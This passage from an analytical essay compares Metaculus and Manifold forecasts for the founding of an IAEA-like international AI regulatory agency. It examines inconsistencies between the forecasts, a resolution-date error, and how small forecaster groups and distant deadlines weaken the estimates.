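Another Metaculus question, open since October 2023, is about a regulatory agency "like IAEA" for transformative AI, which roughly means AI that changes society as much as the industrial revolution did. The deadline is the end of 2029, a year later than for the new organisation. In December 2024, 69 forecasters gave such an agency a 50 per cent chance. Two copies of the site from the same day in June 2026 show 47 per cent with 87 forecasters and 42 per cent with 86. One is probably slightly out of date.

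On the first copy, forecasters gave the agency a 47 per cent chance and the broader category of new AI safety organisations 49 per cent. Any agency of this kind that three G7 countries joined before 2029 would almost certainly count as a new organisation too. The agency therefore can't be more likely than a new organisation over the same period, unless forecasters expect an agency with fewer than three G7 members.

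The extra year explains part of the discrepancy. If the agency's 47 per cent reflects a constant founding rate, about 37 points of it fall before 2029. That leaves only 12 points for every other kind of organisation, including informal ones that ministers could set up in months. Those 12 points look too low, given that the IAEA took nearly four years to go from a speech to its first conference.

The numbers fit better if we assume that an agency would take years to negotiate and so would probably open late. If half of the 47 points fell in 2029, about 25 would be left for other bodies before then. The two groups of forecasters may also have had different members, and some may have read "like IAEA" loosely enough to include an agency without inspectors.

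Prices on Manifold are harder to reconcile. In December 2025 its copy of the agency question stood at 66 per cent, while a question about a global organisation responsible for AI safety and regulation by the end of 2028 stood at 40 per cent. At a constant rate, 66 per cent by the end of 2029 implies about 56 per cent by the end of 2028. Traders were therefore giving the specific kind of body a better chance than the general one, unless they thought the agency was especially likely to be created in 2029. Psychologists call this mistake the conjunction fallacy, and people often make it when the specific case is easier to picture.

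Forecasters think treaties between the great powers are much less likely. In June 2026, 31 Metaculus forecasters gave a US–China treaty on AI a 12 per cent chance by 2030, and 110 gave a 5 per cent chance to one that would limit the development of artificial general intelligence. If all these forecasts are right, an AI agency will probably start without a treaty between the two countries that have most of the computing power. Such an agency would resemble the IAEA much less, because the IAEA had both Cold War superpowers as founding members.

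In Manifold's *Will a international AI watchdog body enter into force*, twenty traders gave an IAEA-like body a 64 per cent chance of doing so by the end of May 2027. The deadline is four years after a May 2023 open letter on AI risk, because the IAEA's statute came into force less than four years after Eisenhower's speech. A body could qualify with ratification by only one state, provided at least two major news sources then compared it to the IAEA. Neither the United States nor China has to be a member.

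The criteria also mistakenly require those reports to be available by 31 May 2023, one day after the letter, so under a literal reading the market can only resolve No. Traders presumably ignored the date, but the error makes the price of 64 per cent hard to use as evidence.

### Small crowds and a distant deadline

A crowd of forecasters can consider things that a founding rate leaves out, such as who is president or what ministers said last week. Pooling many people's estimates also cancels some individual errors. How well this works depends on how many people take part, how much they know and whether they keep their forecasts up to date.

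On the agency question, Metaculus showed a range of 20 to 65 per cent around the December 2024 forecast of 50 per cent. This range normally covers the middle half of the forecasts. If the 86 people who forecast the new organisation disagreed as much, their median would have a standard error of about 4.5 percentage points. Another 86 people of the same kind could then easily have arrived at 30 or 40 per cent instead of 35. Metaculus normally gives recent forecasts more weight, which reduces the effective number of people and increases the error.

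Smaller groups are even less reliable. In Metaculus' *Forecast 2025 With Future Perfect*, a collaboration with the news site Vox, the median forecast from six people was 40 per cent for the same agency in the same month. At a 2023 workshop on AI policy, an average of five or six people answered each question. Metaculus afterwards warned readers to treat the forecasts as having "low to moderate resilience", meaning that a little new information or a few new participants could change them considerably. The question on a new organisation has about 15 times as many forecasters, but most of them could still share the same mistaken assumption.

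The distant deadline also gives forecasters little reason to revise old numbers, because they will get no feedback until January 2029 unless governments found a qualifying body first. Even a near deadline doesn't always help when few people are paying attention. In December 2025 the probability on Manifold of a global AI watchdog in London by 1 January 2026 was still 8 per cent. The eventual result will also be weak evidence of how good the forecast was, because a 35 per cent chance is compatible with either outcome.

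The calculations start on 5 December 2026, so they cover a shorter period than the crowd's forecasts. Assuming a constant rate, the crowd's 35 per cent in July corresponds to about 30 per cent from that date, well inside the calculated range. June's 49 per cent corresponds to about 42 per cent, just above the range. The apparent agreement therefore depends on using the July forecast rather than the one made six weeks earlier.

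This agreement is also weaker confirmation than two separate methods would normally provide, because forecasters who wanted a starting point probably looked at the same few precedents, mainly the International Network and the Global Partnership on AI. They also had to decide whether such loosely organised bodies count, and in the calculations that choice alone moves the chance from 21 to 37 per cent.
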